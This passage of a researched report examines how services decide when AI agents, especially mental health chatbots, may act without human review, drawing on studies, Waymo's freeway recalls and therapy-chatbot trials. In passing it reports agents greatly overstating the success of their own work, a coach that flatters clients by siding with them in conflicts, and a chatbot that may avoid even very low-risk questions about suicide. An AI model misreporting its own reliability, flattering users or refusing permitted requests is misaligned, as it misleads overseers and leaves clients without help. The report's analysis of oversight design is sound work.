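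The "expert" labels were the benchmark's own answers, which the researchers had corrected with AI assistance, so the study is a better test of the statistics than of working with real experts. On a subset of hard questions, the method approved no rule at the 5% tolerance in any of 30 repetitions, even with 800 labels. The best rule's error rate was only about 1.5%, but the labels were spread over three minimum scores and were too few to show that the rate was within the tolerance.

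### Agents that misjudge their own work

Many oversight policies use the agent's own confidence as the score, which is risky because agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to review finished solutions to 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct. Agents built on the same models had produced the solutions.

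| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A confidence threshold can still work when an agent is overconfident. If an agent claimed 95% confidence in all its right answers and 85% in all its wrong ones, a threshold of 90% would separate them perfectly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' stated confidence can help rank cases but isn't a probability until someone recalibrates it.

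The worse problem in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment was that the models gave a correct solution a higher estimate than an incorrect one only 51–58% of the time, barely better than chance. Telling the models to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic and seemed to improve this ranking for two of the three, though the sample was too small to be sure. These models are about a year old, but the newer ones in the READY study were only moderately better on that study's task, at 56–71%.

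Training may help an agent judge which cases to pass to a person. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for confidence that matched its eventual results. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without its overall performance getting worse. So far the evidence comes from small models in text-based games.

Letting the model decide when to ask for help is even less predictable. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models have very different built-in thresholds for escalating, which can't be predicted from their size or design. Two models from the same family, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, differed by 38 percentage points. A service's escalation rate could therefore change sharply when it switches to a larger version of its model, even if its clients stay the same.

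### When the cases change

A threshold can also stop working when the agent's instructions or its clients change. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a threshold that limited a model's errors to 10% of the questions it answered. A more formal prompt made little difference, but a prompt asking the model to reason first raised the error rate under the same threshold to 20.3%. Recalibrating the threshold on a few hundred labelled examples cut the error rate to 6.7%. However, the model then answered only 36% of questions, so a service would need people to handle the other 64%.

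Even if nothing changes over time, one threshold can protect some clients much better than others. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found that a single threshold for all languages was stricter than necessary for widely used ones and too lenient for harder ones. Separate thresholds met the target in every language, but the share of cases needing human review then varied widely. A mental health service would need the most reviewers in the languages its agent handles worst, and clinicians who speak those languages may be the hardest to find.

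Proving that each group of cases is safe takes many more cases than proving that the service is safe overall. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent with a true error rate of 5% and a limit of 10% on errors among released outputs. A service with one group needs 179 released cases for an 80% chance of proving that the agent meets the limit. A service with 50 groups needs 450 cases in each group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, it needs 13,407 in each group. A service that can't collect that many could merge similar groups, at the risk of hiding a bad result in one of them, or keep supervising the groups it can't test.

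### When some failures are much worse than others

A reliability target counts a clumsy reply and a missed suicidal statement as one failure each. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could prevent it, and what the review costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar approach to content moderation, weighing the harm from an undetected error against the cost of review.

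For one type of failure, review is worth its cost when the chance of that failure exceeds

cost of review ÷ (reviewer sensitivity × cost of the failure).

Suppose a review costs £5, clinicians catch 60% of errors, and a clumsy reply does £10 worth of harm. Review is then worth its cost only if the reply is more than 83% likely to be clumsy. But a missed danger sign costs £20,000, based on the earlier figures of one death per 100 uncaught critical failures and £2 million per death prevented, so review is worth its cost whenever the chance of missing one exceeds about 1 in 2,400. No agent in these studies can estimate its own chance of error anywhere near that precisely.

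For such cases, READY lets the service add a limit alongside the reliability target, either on the probability of a particular severe event or on the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, nine have a loss of 1, one has a loss of 100, and the rest have no loss. The average loss is 10.9 among the worst ten but only about 0.1 across all 1,000. The policy qualifies only if the upper confidence bound on the chosen measure is within the limit. The service has to define the losses and the limit before it sees the test results.

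The constraint doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed. The worst 1% of the 375 test cases in the READY study would be about four cases, far too few for a useful bound. Chatrath and colleagues say that a service with so little evidence shouldn't relax its limit.

Until a service has enough evidence, it can escalate some types of case however confident the agent is. Chatrath and colleagues tried a rule like this as a comparison, sending every "missing data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person. On average, it needed slightly less review than confidence alone, 48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%, because those verdicts were wrong much more often than a plain yes or no. They had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The mental health service could likewise escalate every conversation with a recognised sign of danger and use the confidence threshold only for the rest. The agent's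 score would still determine whether clients who show no recognised sign are escalated, so the service would need to keep sampling the conversations it does not escalate.

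## Granting, limiting and withdrawing autonomy

An oversight policy that has passed its test takes effect only when someone with the authority to approve it does so. That person has to state which work the approval covers, how the service will check the agent afterwards, and what will return the agent to supervision.

### Who signs, and for which work

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that delegate work to AI, requires a named person to be accountable for every output, however autonomous the agent is. That person need not read everything, but should at least verify that the monitoring worked. Bara argues that if only a "process" is accountable, nobody has enough incentive to keep checking carefully. But an accountable person who can't stop the agent will merely take the blame for it. In the mental health service, this person could be a clinical director who does not report to the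 product team and can restore prior review at any time.

Each approval for an agent to work autonomously should cover one kind of work. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that lets an agent install routine software updates alone but requires a human-approved plan for any change to the login system. Months later, the team revises these rules using its record for each kind of change. A mental health service could likewise let its agent handle appointments alone while clinicians still approve replies about medication.

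Granting autonomy for some kinds of work and not others only works if software can tell which kind a message involves. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) tested a filter that sent database questions either to a fixed script or to a model that could reason about them. The filter wrongly sent 2.6% of naturally reworded questions to the script, and 26% of questions near the boundary between the two types. A client's message such as "cancel all my appointments, I won't need them" is near the boundary between a scheduling request and a crisis.

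Bara's stricter decision table requires a person to review every output if an error could have serious legal, financial, safety or reputational consequences, no matter how good the agent's record is. Under that rule, a therapy chatbot could never operate autonomously, however low its intervention rate. This is a sensible default for a service whose clients could see a clinician instead, but it doesn't account for the harm to people who would otherwise get no care.

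### The Digital Apprentice rule

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja move each of an agent's skills through four stages: observation, practice drafts that a supervisor reviews, real drafts that a person approves, and acting alone under continuous monitoring. To start practice drafts, the agent needs only to complete a set number of sessions and get a person's authorisation. For each later promotion, the correction rate must be at or below a limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. The skill must also pass any validated quality score, and a person must authorise the promotion.

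The software automatically returns the agent to a lower level of autonomy if ρ exceeds a second limit or if new requests look too different from familiar ones. To regain its autonomy, the agent must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation.

### Six windows of invented data

Suppose the chatbot's replies about sleep problems are at the third stage, so a person approves each one. Each window contains 500 replies, the promotion limit is 2%, the demotion limit is 4%, and 95% of replies must reach the pass mark for quality. Once the chatbot acts alone, clinicians review 100 randomly chosen replies from each window after clients have received them.

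| Window | Replies corrected | ρ | ρ three windows earlier | Replies reaching the quality mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 of 500 | 6.0% | – | 90% | Stays supervised |
| 2 | 20 of 500 | 4.0% | – | 93% | Stays supervised |
| 3 | 9 of 500 | 1.8% | – | 95% | Stays supervised, as there is no earlier window to compare |
| 4 | 8 of 500 | 1.6% | 6.0% | 94% | Stays supervised because of the quality score |
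| 5 | 7 of 500 | 1.4% | 4.0% | 96% | The clinical director signs, and the agent acts alone |
| 6 | 5 of 100 | 5.0% | 1.8% | 95% | The software restores supervision |

The demotion is probably justified. If the agent's true rate of bad replies were still 1.4%, a sample of 100 would contain five or more just over 1% of the time. The automatic quality score still passed in window 6, so on its own it would have given no sign of a problem.

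The promotion is more doubtful because the rule compares only the observed rate with the limit, and seven corrections in 500 replies are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6% (the 95% upper bound). Showing that the true rate was below 2% would have required four or fewer corrections, even if clinicians caught every error.

The improvement condition is also a poor test of readiness, because it measures whether the agent is still learning. An agent with a steady true rate of 1%, half the promotion limit, would have a lower ρ than three windows earlier only about 44% of the time, by chance. Bara's rule avoids this problem by requiring an error rate below the limit, no critical errors, and a minimum time at each level: three work cycles at the first, five at the second and eight at the third. Bara describes these numbers as estimates that still need testing.

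Weber and Taneja's small pilot didn't test their promotion rule either, so it doesn't show whether agents that meet the rule's conditions are safe to leave alone. An AI judge scored the system's answers on six qualities, including actionability and safety. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned an expert's methods, fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers. These scores suggest that the software can detect and repair a drop in quality, at least as the judge measures it. The pilot reported no confidence intervals, and both researchers work for Pheo, a company that builds such systems.

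### Why demotion should be faster than promotion

Promoting a good agent a month late wastes a month of clinicians' time, while demoting a bad one a month late exposes clients to another month of bad replies. Evidence against an agent also accumulates faster than evidence for it. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would make five or more errors in 100 replies less than 0.4% of the time, so one sample with that many errors is good evidence that the agent's rate is higher than 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 replies without an error.

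Bara lets any team member demote an agent without formal approval, partly to counter the pressure on organisations to keep delegating more. *Making Agents More Consistent* also requires no authorisation to reduce an agent's autonomy.

The demotion limit should nevertheless be higher than the promotion limit. If both were 2%, an agent with a true rate of 1.4% would exceed the limit in about one sample of 100 in six, and clinicians would keep taking the work back and releasing it again. With a demotion limit of 4%, the agent would exceed it in about one sample in 74. However, the higher limit can let real deterioration go unnoticed for longer. If the true rate rose to 4%, each sample would have only a 37% chance of triggering demotion, although at 8% the chance would be 91%. Larger samples make both unnecessary demotions and missed deterioration less common.

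Demotion also requires staff. If clinicians have been reviewing a fifth of replies, full review means five times as much reading, possibly starting that afternoon. Bara's framework demotes an agent when there are too few reviewers, but if clinicians have only been sampling the agent's replies, demotion creates more reviewing, so the service would also have to give the agent fewer clients. In Weber and Taneja's later paper, an agent can be promoted only if a check shows that whatever would take back the work still functions. A mental health service could check this by practising a return to full review for one shift before the director signs. Bara's framework also schedules periods of work without AI, so that people keep the skills they would need.

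An action that an agent started before its autonomy was reduced can still take effect afterwards. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is queued when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. If the software checked the order only when it entered the queue, the order would still go through. Shajari's system numbers each state of the agent's permissions and checks the number again just before the action takes effect. In tests with a simulated broker, it rejected outdated orders. A chatbot that schedules follow-up messages needs a similar check, or clients could receive unreviewed messages days after the service restored supervision.

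### Measuring after prior review ends

Once the agent acts alone, the service can no longer measure an override rate. It can instead review a random sample of the agent's actions afterwards. Reviewers should use the same definition of a necessary correction as before. Trying the new review on drafts for a month before the change would show whether the two methods produce similar rates.

Bara suggests starting with a 20% sample of the agent's work and reducing it as the error rate stabilizes. In his illustrative scenario, a software team raises the sample from 15% to 25% after finding an error in unsampled work, but does not demote the agent.

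A random sample works for common errors but is slow to reveal rare ones. At the panel's limit of 2 critical failures per 10,000 conversations, a service with 100,000 conversations a year would have 20. A 20% sample would include four of them on average, and clinicians who catch 75% would find three. If the true rate doubled, they would find six a year, or one every two months. So the service also needs to follow up complaints, safety alerts and later corrections, and to read a larger share of risky conversations, as Grow Therapy's reviewers do. Only the random part of the sample gives a direct estimate of the overall rate.

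Bara would demote an agent immediately after any critical error, which conflicts with setting a limit above zero for such errors. If the limit is 20 critical failures a year and the service finds all of them, it would have to restore supervision about every 18 days, even for an agent exactly at the limit. A workable compromise is to pause autonomy for the affected kind of conversation after a single critical failure, find the cause, and then decide whether to make the restriction permanent. A failure that the same message can trigger again is more serious than one that nobody can reproduce.

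Some faults affect every skill at once, because the same model handles them all. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on AI agents that repair computer networks, describes a "circuit breaker" for such faults. If failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system goes back to suggesting actions for people to carry out.

None of these triggers works if reviewers have stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja's later paper proposes tracking how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject something and whether they open the evidence. If reviewers approve changes within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the system can no longer prepare changes without supervision. A service could apply the same rule to promotions, and keep planting errors in the sample to measure what reviewers catch.

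### What a change should trigger

A new model version restarts the statistical count, so it should also end the approval. Shajari takes this position on agents that learn or modify themselves, arguing that permission to act should not automatically survive the change. The service can keep running, with the old version replying to clients while the new one writes drafts in the background for clinicians to judge. Clients never see those drafts, so the drafts reveal little about how a whole conversation with the new version would develop, and a period of prior review should follow.

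Rerunning past cases is quicker. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically demoting a coding agent if a rerun shows that an error measure has exceeded its limit, for example because of a model upgrade. A bad result is a good reason to withdraw autonomy, but passing is only a weak reason to keep it, because the developer may have tuned the new version on the same cases.

| Change | Immediate response | What would restore or extend autonomy |
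|---|---|---|
| New model version | Keep the old version, or return to prior review | A new record for the new version |
| New client group, such as teenagers | Supervise conversations with that group | A large enough record from that group |
| New task, such as advice on medication | Start with observation or practice drafts | Promotion through every stage |
| New clinical guidance | Supervise the topics it affects | Updated instructions and a new review of those topics |
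| No crisis team at night | Stop autonomous conversations at night | Staff who can take escalations |

In the last row, the agent has not changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent that its owners approved assuming normal market conditions. If the market crashes, the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply, so the system lowers the agent's limits or requires human approval.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of a rise in corrections: the agent has got worse, the experts have changed how they work, or the organisation has changed its scoring. The rise alone doesn't show which has happened. If clinicians adopt new advice on sleep medication, for example, they will start correcting replies that they approved last month. Supervision is still the right immediate response, because clients are receiving outdated advice, but the remedy is to update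 the agent's instructions. If only the scoring has changed, the service should rescore old replies before comparing correction rates.

### How Waymo removed the driver

Driverless cars are the most developed precedent for such a procedure. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), before the company makes a major change, such as removing the trained operator or adding new kinds of road, it considers all its evidence, rather than a single number, to judge whether the change would create an unreasonable risk. If Waymo hasn't established that the cars are ready, it delays the change.

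*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle et al., 2025) outlines Waymo's approval guidelines, which contain twelve acceptance criteria. The criteria cover performance in the intended place and use, the treatment of known risks, and whether monitoring can catch new ones, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). Waymo (2025) says it repeats the analysis as circumstances change. A mental health service that followed this model would treat the intervention rate as one piece of evidence among several. This makes it easier to account for a danger that hasn't yet caused an intervention, but harder for outsiders to check the decision, especially when a company is judging its own product.

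Waymo introduced freeway driving in stages, first with a safety driver aboard. In 2024 employees began taking driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, and paying customers followed (Engadget, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). When the company opened these rides to the public in three areas in November 2025, one of its engineering directors noted that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Construction and police activity both later caused problems for Waymo's freeway service.

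### How California withdrew autonomy on freeways

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, shows that the company itself restricted freeway driving before deciding on a recall. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. A separate Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

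When an agent's serious failures are rare, it works well if one group can impose a temporary restriction within a day and another can take weeks to decide what should follow. After one car drove into floodwater in April, Waymo restricted driving that same day in places at risk of flooding, and its Safety Board met four days later (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*).

But the freeway repair did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

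On 11 November, the California DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The DMV acted on near misses, since nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes, and it cited no numerical limit. The department says in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, Waymo can test on freeways with specialists at the wheel, which amounts to a return to supervised operation there.

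City service continued, including more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The company's overall record would not have justified stopping it. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). That average is little evidence of how safely its cars handle closed freeway lanes, just as a chatbot's overall correction rate is little evidence of how well it replies to clients with psychosis. Separate approvals for each setting let the DMV stop the dangerous part of the service and leave the rest.

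The second ban also shows why a repair alone should not restore autonomy. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. It updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the company said the remedy was in place (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). For the mental health service, a repaired agent should go back to prior review and build a new record on the kind of conversation it got wrong.

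A chatbot is harder to restrict than a car in one respect, because it has to infer from a client's words that the conversation has become a crisis, whereas a car can use a map to detect that it is about to enter a freeway. If the service withdrew autonomy because the chatbot missed hints of suicide, it couldn't rely on the same chatbot to recognise the conversations that now need a clinician. The service would need either a separate detector that had passed its own test on such hints or prior review of every conversation in which they might appear.

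## Mental health support: which failures count and what rates can be defended

A service needs conversations that contain hints of suicide to test whether a detector recognises them, and most conversations contain none. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
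|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide was still in use in August 2026, when NPR calculated in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that it would mean over 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users.

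A service that people join for mental health support should expect a higher rate. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a support chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in six, or 1%. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 0.4% and 2.2%. The 1% figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which counts people instead of conversations and covers only explicit planning or intent.

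The people most at risk may be more likely to bring their problems to a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support or other mental health help from it. Almost half of the users with severe psychological distress had done so.

### Harm that surfaces late or not at all

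NPR reported that a 29-year-old woman died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Neither her family nor her therapist knew that she was suicidal, and her parents learned of the conversations only months after her death. A service that allowed 30 days for errors to surface would have recorded no harm.

Companies may never learn of such a death. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, Alison Darcy writes that Woebot detected no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million users. The company looked for them in users' reports, follow-up surveys and transcripts containing concerning language. Some of those users must have been hospitalised or died, for whatever reason, during the period they used the app. Unless the company counted only events it attributed to Woebot, it probably never learned of most serious events. Trials have often been no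 better at finding harm. The collection cites a systematic review in which only two trials explicitly monitored adverse events, though more recent studies have begun to do so.

Danger can also emerge gradually. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that signs of risk may be subtle, spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversations. When Zhang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated ten-round conversations, four recognised all eight cases of severe risk, but each of the six missed between 10 and 18 of the 23 moderate cases. The models are old now, but a test that includes only obvious emergencies would still overstate how well a detector works.

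### Disputed replies and needless escalations

Reviewers can't count bad replies consistently if they disagree about what a good one is. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, some psychiatrists scored systematically higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Adding more psychiatrists would not remove this difference. The researchers suggest that the psychiatrists disagreed about replies on suicide because they differed in how much risk they tolerated and how directive they thought a chatbot should be.

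Clinicians can also disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash and other models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. For questions clinicians had rated as very low risk, Ash answered directly about 5% of the time, while GPT-5 always did. If a client asks how many Americans die by suicide each year, for example, Ash might ask why they want to know. Stamatis and colleagues concede that this could be good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance. If reviewers correct only dangerous replies, avoidant ones won't count towards the intervention rate.

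Escalating a case needlessly also does harm. At Grow Therapy, reviewers found that the safety system was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, which was a disproportionate interruption. A client who describes a panic attack and gets a suicide hotline number may decide not to mention such symptoms again. None of these studies measured whether clients conceal symptoms, but clients who want to avoid interruptions can easily switch to a general-purpose chatbot, which would not notify their therapist. Scult and colleagues concede that clients could switch, although they say clients generally appreciate a supervised chatbot.

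### Which failures suit a rate limit

A rate limit suits failures that are common enough to count and mild enough for a client to recover from. A severe, rare failure needs a limit so close to zero that the service can't tell from ordinary supervised records whether the agent meets it, so the service needs separate tests for that failure. The table gives a panel a reasonable starting point.

| Failure | Why it is hard to count | Suggested limit |
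|---|---|---|
| Missing suicide risk | It is rare, and reviewers may miss the same hint | Near zero, with separate tests |
| Reinforcing a delusion | It is rare and can build up over a long conversation | Near zero, with separate tests |
| Dangerous medication advice, such as to stop a drug suddenly | The client may not mention the drug or dose at first | Near zero, with separate tests |
| Other unsuitable remarks about medication | Reviewers may disagree about what is general information | A rate per conversation |
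| Encouraging dependence | It shows over weeks, not in one reply | A rate per client |
| Flattery | Each reply may look supportive on its own | A rate per conversation |
| Poor technique | Clinicians disagree about good technique | A rate per conversation, using an agreed form |

The classes overlap, so reviewers should assign each failure to the most severe class that fits. Agreeing with a client that a colleague was rude is flattery, but agreeing that the colleague is controlling the client's thoughts also reinforces a delusion.

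VERA-MH, which Bentley and colleagues validated, shows how a separate test for suicide risk can work. Its simulated clients have one of four levels of risk, from none to immediate, and differ in how openly they disclose it. The scoring form also identifies the first item that led to a bad rating, so developers know what to fix. But the 90 conversations in the validation study came from only ten client profiles, so a chatbot that did well with all ten could still fail with a different kind of client.

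Delusions need their own test because few would appear in a random sample. If 0.07% of a service's clients showed signs of psychosis or mania, a sample of 600 clients would probably include none of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters using the criteria reached substantial agreement, and a single AI judge matched their consensus slightly better than a panel of AI judges did. However, the raters were not specialists and the prompts did not come from real patients, so clinicians should check the judge on the service's own transcripts.

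To test how its coach handles medication, Grow Therapy simulates a client who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking more than the prescribed dose. The coach must send every request for medication advice to the client's clinician, so reviewers only need to check whether it did, not whether its advice was sound.

Dependence is harder to judge from transcripts, because a reply that is harmless once can become harmful if a client keeps returning for it. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%, but it did not publish the rate before or after, so readers cannot compare the result with a limit.

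AI can help reviewers find failures, but it shouldn't assign their severity without supervision. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had a model score 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 for severity and counted scores of 2 or more as harmful. The model flagged 91.5–95.2% of the dialogues that experts considered harmful, but its agreement with them beyond chance was only fair (kappa 0.33–0.39). The experts labelled dialogues only as "harmful" or "not harmful", so the comparison doesn't test whether the model can tell a moderate failure from a critical one.

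### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. They trained it on simulated therapy dialogues written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist (Psychiatric News, 2025). *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

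Therabot users improved significantly more than the waiting-list group at four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. Participants sent an average of 260 messages and rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

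Before the trial, more than 90% of replies from earlier versions had followed good therapeutic practice, which gave the team confidence to proceed. At one reply per message, a 10% failure rate would mean 26 poor replies per participant. The 90% figure was therefore a reasonable standard for starting a trial in which staff would read everything, but not for letting Therabot reply to clients unsupervised.

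The investigators and trained clinicians examined every Therabot reply and contacted participants directly after inappropriate ones, according to a medical news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2025). MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* adds that Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, personally monitored all the messages. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts or similar danger, it displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff apparently did not approve replies in advance, so the trial was closer to autonomous operation with full review afterward than to supervised operation.

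Staff intervened 28 times. Fifteen interventions followed safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention per 1,000 participant messages, which sounds very low, but it is also 26 per 100 participants. At that rate per participant, a service with 10,000 clients would need about 2,600 interventions in eight weeks, or 47 a day.

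Only the 13 corrections are evidence of errors by Therabot. Many of the 15 safety interventions might have been necessary even if every reply had been perfect, because a suicidal client may need help from a person whatever the chatbot writes. Even if better models nearly eliminated corrections, a service could still need more than 1,400 safety interventions per 10,000 clients.

The trial is good evidence that people with these conditions can benefit from a chatbot that staff monitor closely. It is much weaker evidence about unsupervised use, because nobody knows what would have happened in those 28 cases if staff had not intervened. Comparing users with a waiting list also can't separate Therabot's effect from that of daily attention. Even if none of the 106 users had come to serious harm, the result would have ruled out only rates of serious harm above about 2.8%. Jacobson warned that the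 trial did not validate commercial therapy apps, which he thought were unlikely to have trained researchers monitoring them. Michael Heinz, the first author, concluded that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. He also wanted researchers to quantify the risks, and improvements in models since 2025 don't remove that need.

Other trials are no larger. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* followed 81 users of the generative version of Woebot for two weeks. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) divided 185 adults among a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and a group that only completed assessments. Comparing two chatbots helps to show whether the therapeutic design matters. But with roughly 60 people in each group, even seeing no serious harms in a group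 could rule out only serious-harm rates above about 5%.

### Grow Therapy's coaching conversations

Grow Therapy's coach has handled far more conversations than any of these trials, but with a safeguard that many chatbot users lack, since every client already has a human therapist. Scult and colleagues describe three layers of oversight:

1. **Preventive design.** Psychologists write instructions that forbid the coach to diagnose, recommend medication, guide trauma work or handle a crisis. Therapists and outside security specialists test it before release.
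2. **Real-time monitoring.** The monitor doesn't only pause conversations when it detects a serious risk. If it has a milder concern, the system checks on the client, for instance by asking whether they feel safe at home. After a pause, the client's therapist decides whether to restore access.
3. **Continuous evaluation.** Clinicians use what they find in flagged and randomly chosen conversations to adjust the instructions and the monitor's thresholds.

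Scult and colleagues doubt that reviewers can stay alert, and they also reject review of every output as unworkable at this scale. The scale objection is weaker than it looks, because a company with more than 25,000 clinicians in its network could probably staff the review. The coach had 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or roughly 1,160 a day. If a clinician takes five minutes to read one, reading them all would take about 97 hours a day, which 16 clinicians could cover by reading for six hours each. Approving each reply before it goes out would be much less practical, because clients would have to wait for an answer, including at night.

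The clinicians who read the conversations found two problems that automatic scoring had not resolved. The coach gave needless crisis warnings after panic symptoms, and it tended to side with clients in conflicts with other people. It retained so much of each conversation that its replies increasingly reflected the client's view, so the company shortened its memory. Both problems support having clinicians read transcripts even when an AI scores all of them.

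After the panic cases, the company relaxed the relevant thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced unnecessary interruptions without compromising the detection of real danger, but they give no figures. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of crises, a monitor would have to catch about 300 in a row. If 1% of conversations involve a crisis, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many. The company may have used simulated crises instead, but readers can't judge how strong the evidence was.

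The paper also gives no intervention rate or numerical threshold for safe operation. It doesn't report how often the monitor paused a conversation, how many of those pauses were unnecessary or how many crises the monitor missed. Its closest thing to an outcome is an AI evaluator's judgement that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, with no comparison group. All five authors work for Grow Therapy, advise it or collaborate with it on research. Other services can learn from how the company organises its oversight, but they can't use the paper to set a numerical limit.

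### Technical ability and treatment effectiveness

A chatbot could follow every instruction and still not help its clients. *AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between following instructions and helping clients central to its five levels of AI for psychotherapy, psychiatry and counselling.

| Level | What the system can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | Answer exam-style questions and explain conditions | Provide all the therapy |
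| 2. Elementary | Carry out single techniques coherently within a session | Plan the treatment and oversee each use |
| 3. Integration | Connect several sessions and form a basic picture of the case | Supervise continuously, because the system often stops at risk or ambiguity |
| 4. Saturation | Deliver most of a standard treatment over months | Step in occasionally, for crises or unusual cases |
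| 5. Mastery | In theory, treat almost any case from start to finish | In theory, nothing |

Schuster and colleagues consider level 5 purely hypothetical with current technology. Their levels describe what a system can do, whereas those of Feng and colleagues describe the role left to the user. Schuster and colleagues point out that simple systems can have a great deal of autonomy and some clinical effect.

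Schuster and colleagues treat technical autonomy and clinical effectiveness as separate dimensions, because therapy also depends on the client's motivation and expectations and on the relationship with the therapist. Unlike a passenger in a driverless car, a client has to take an active part in treatment. In research on internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, unguided programmes have at times produced worse outcomes than face-to-face therapy, though recent work suggests that the difference between guided and unguided programmes is more nuanced. Schuster and colleagues still expect formats that involve a human therapist to remain more effective for the foreseeable future.

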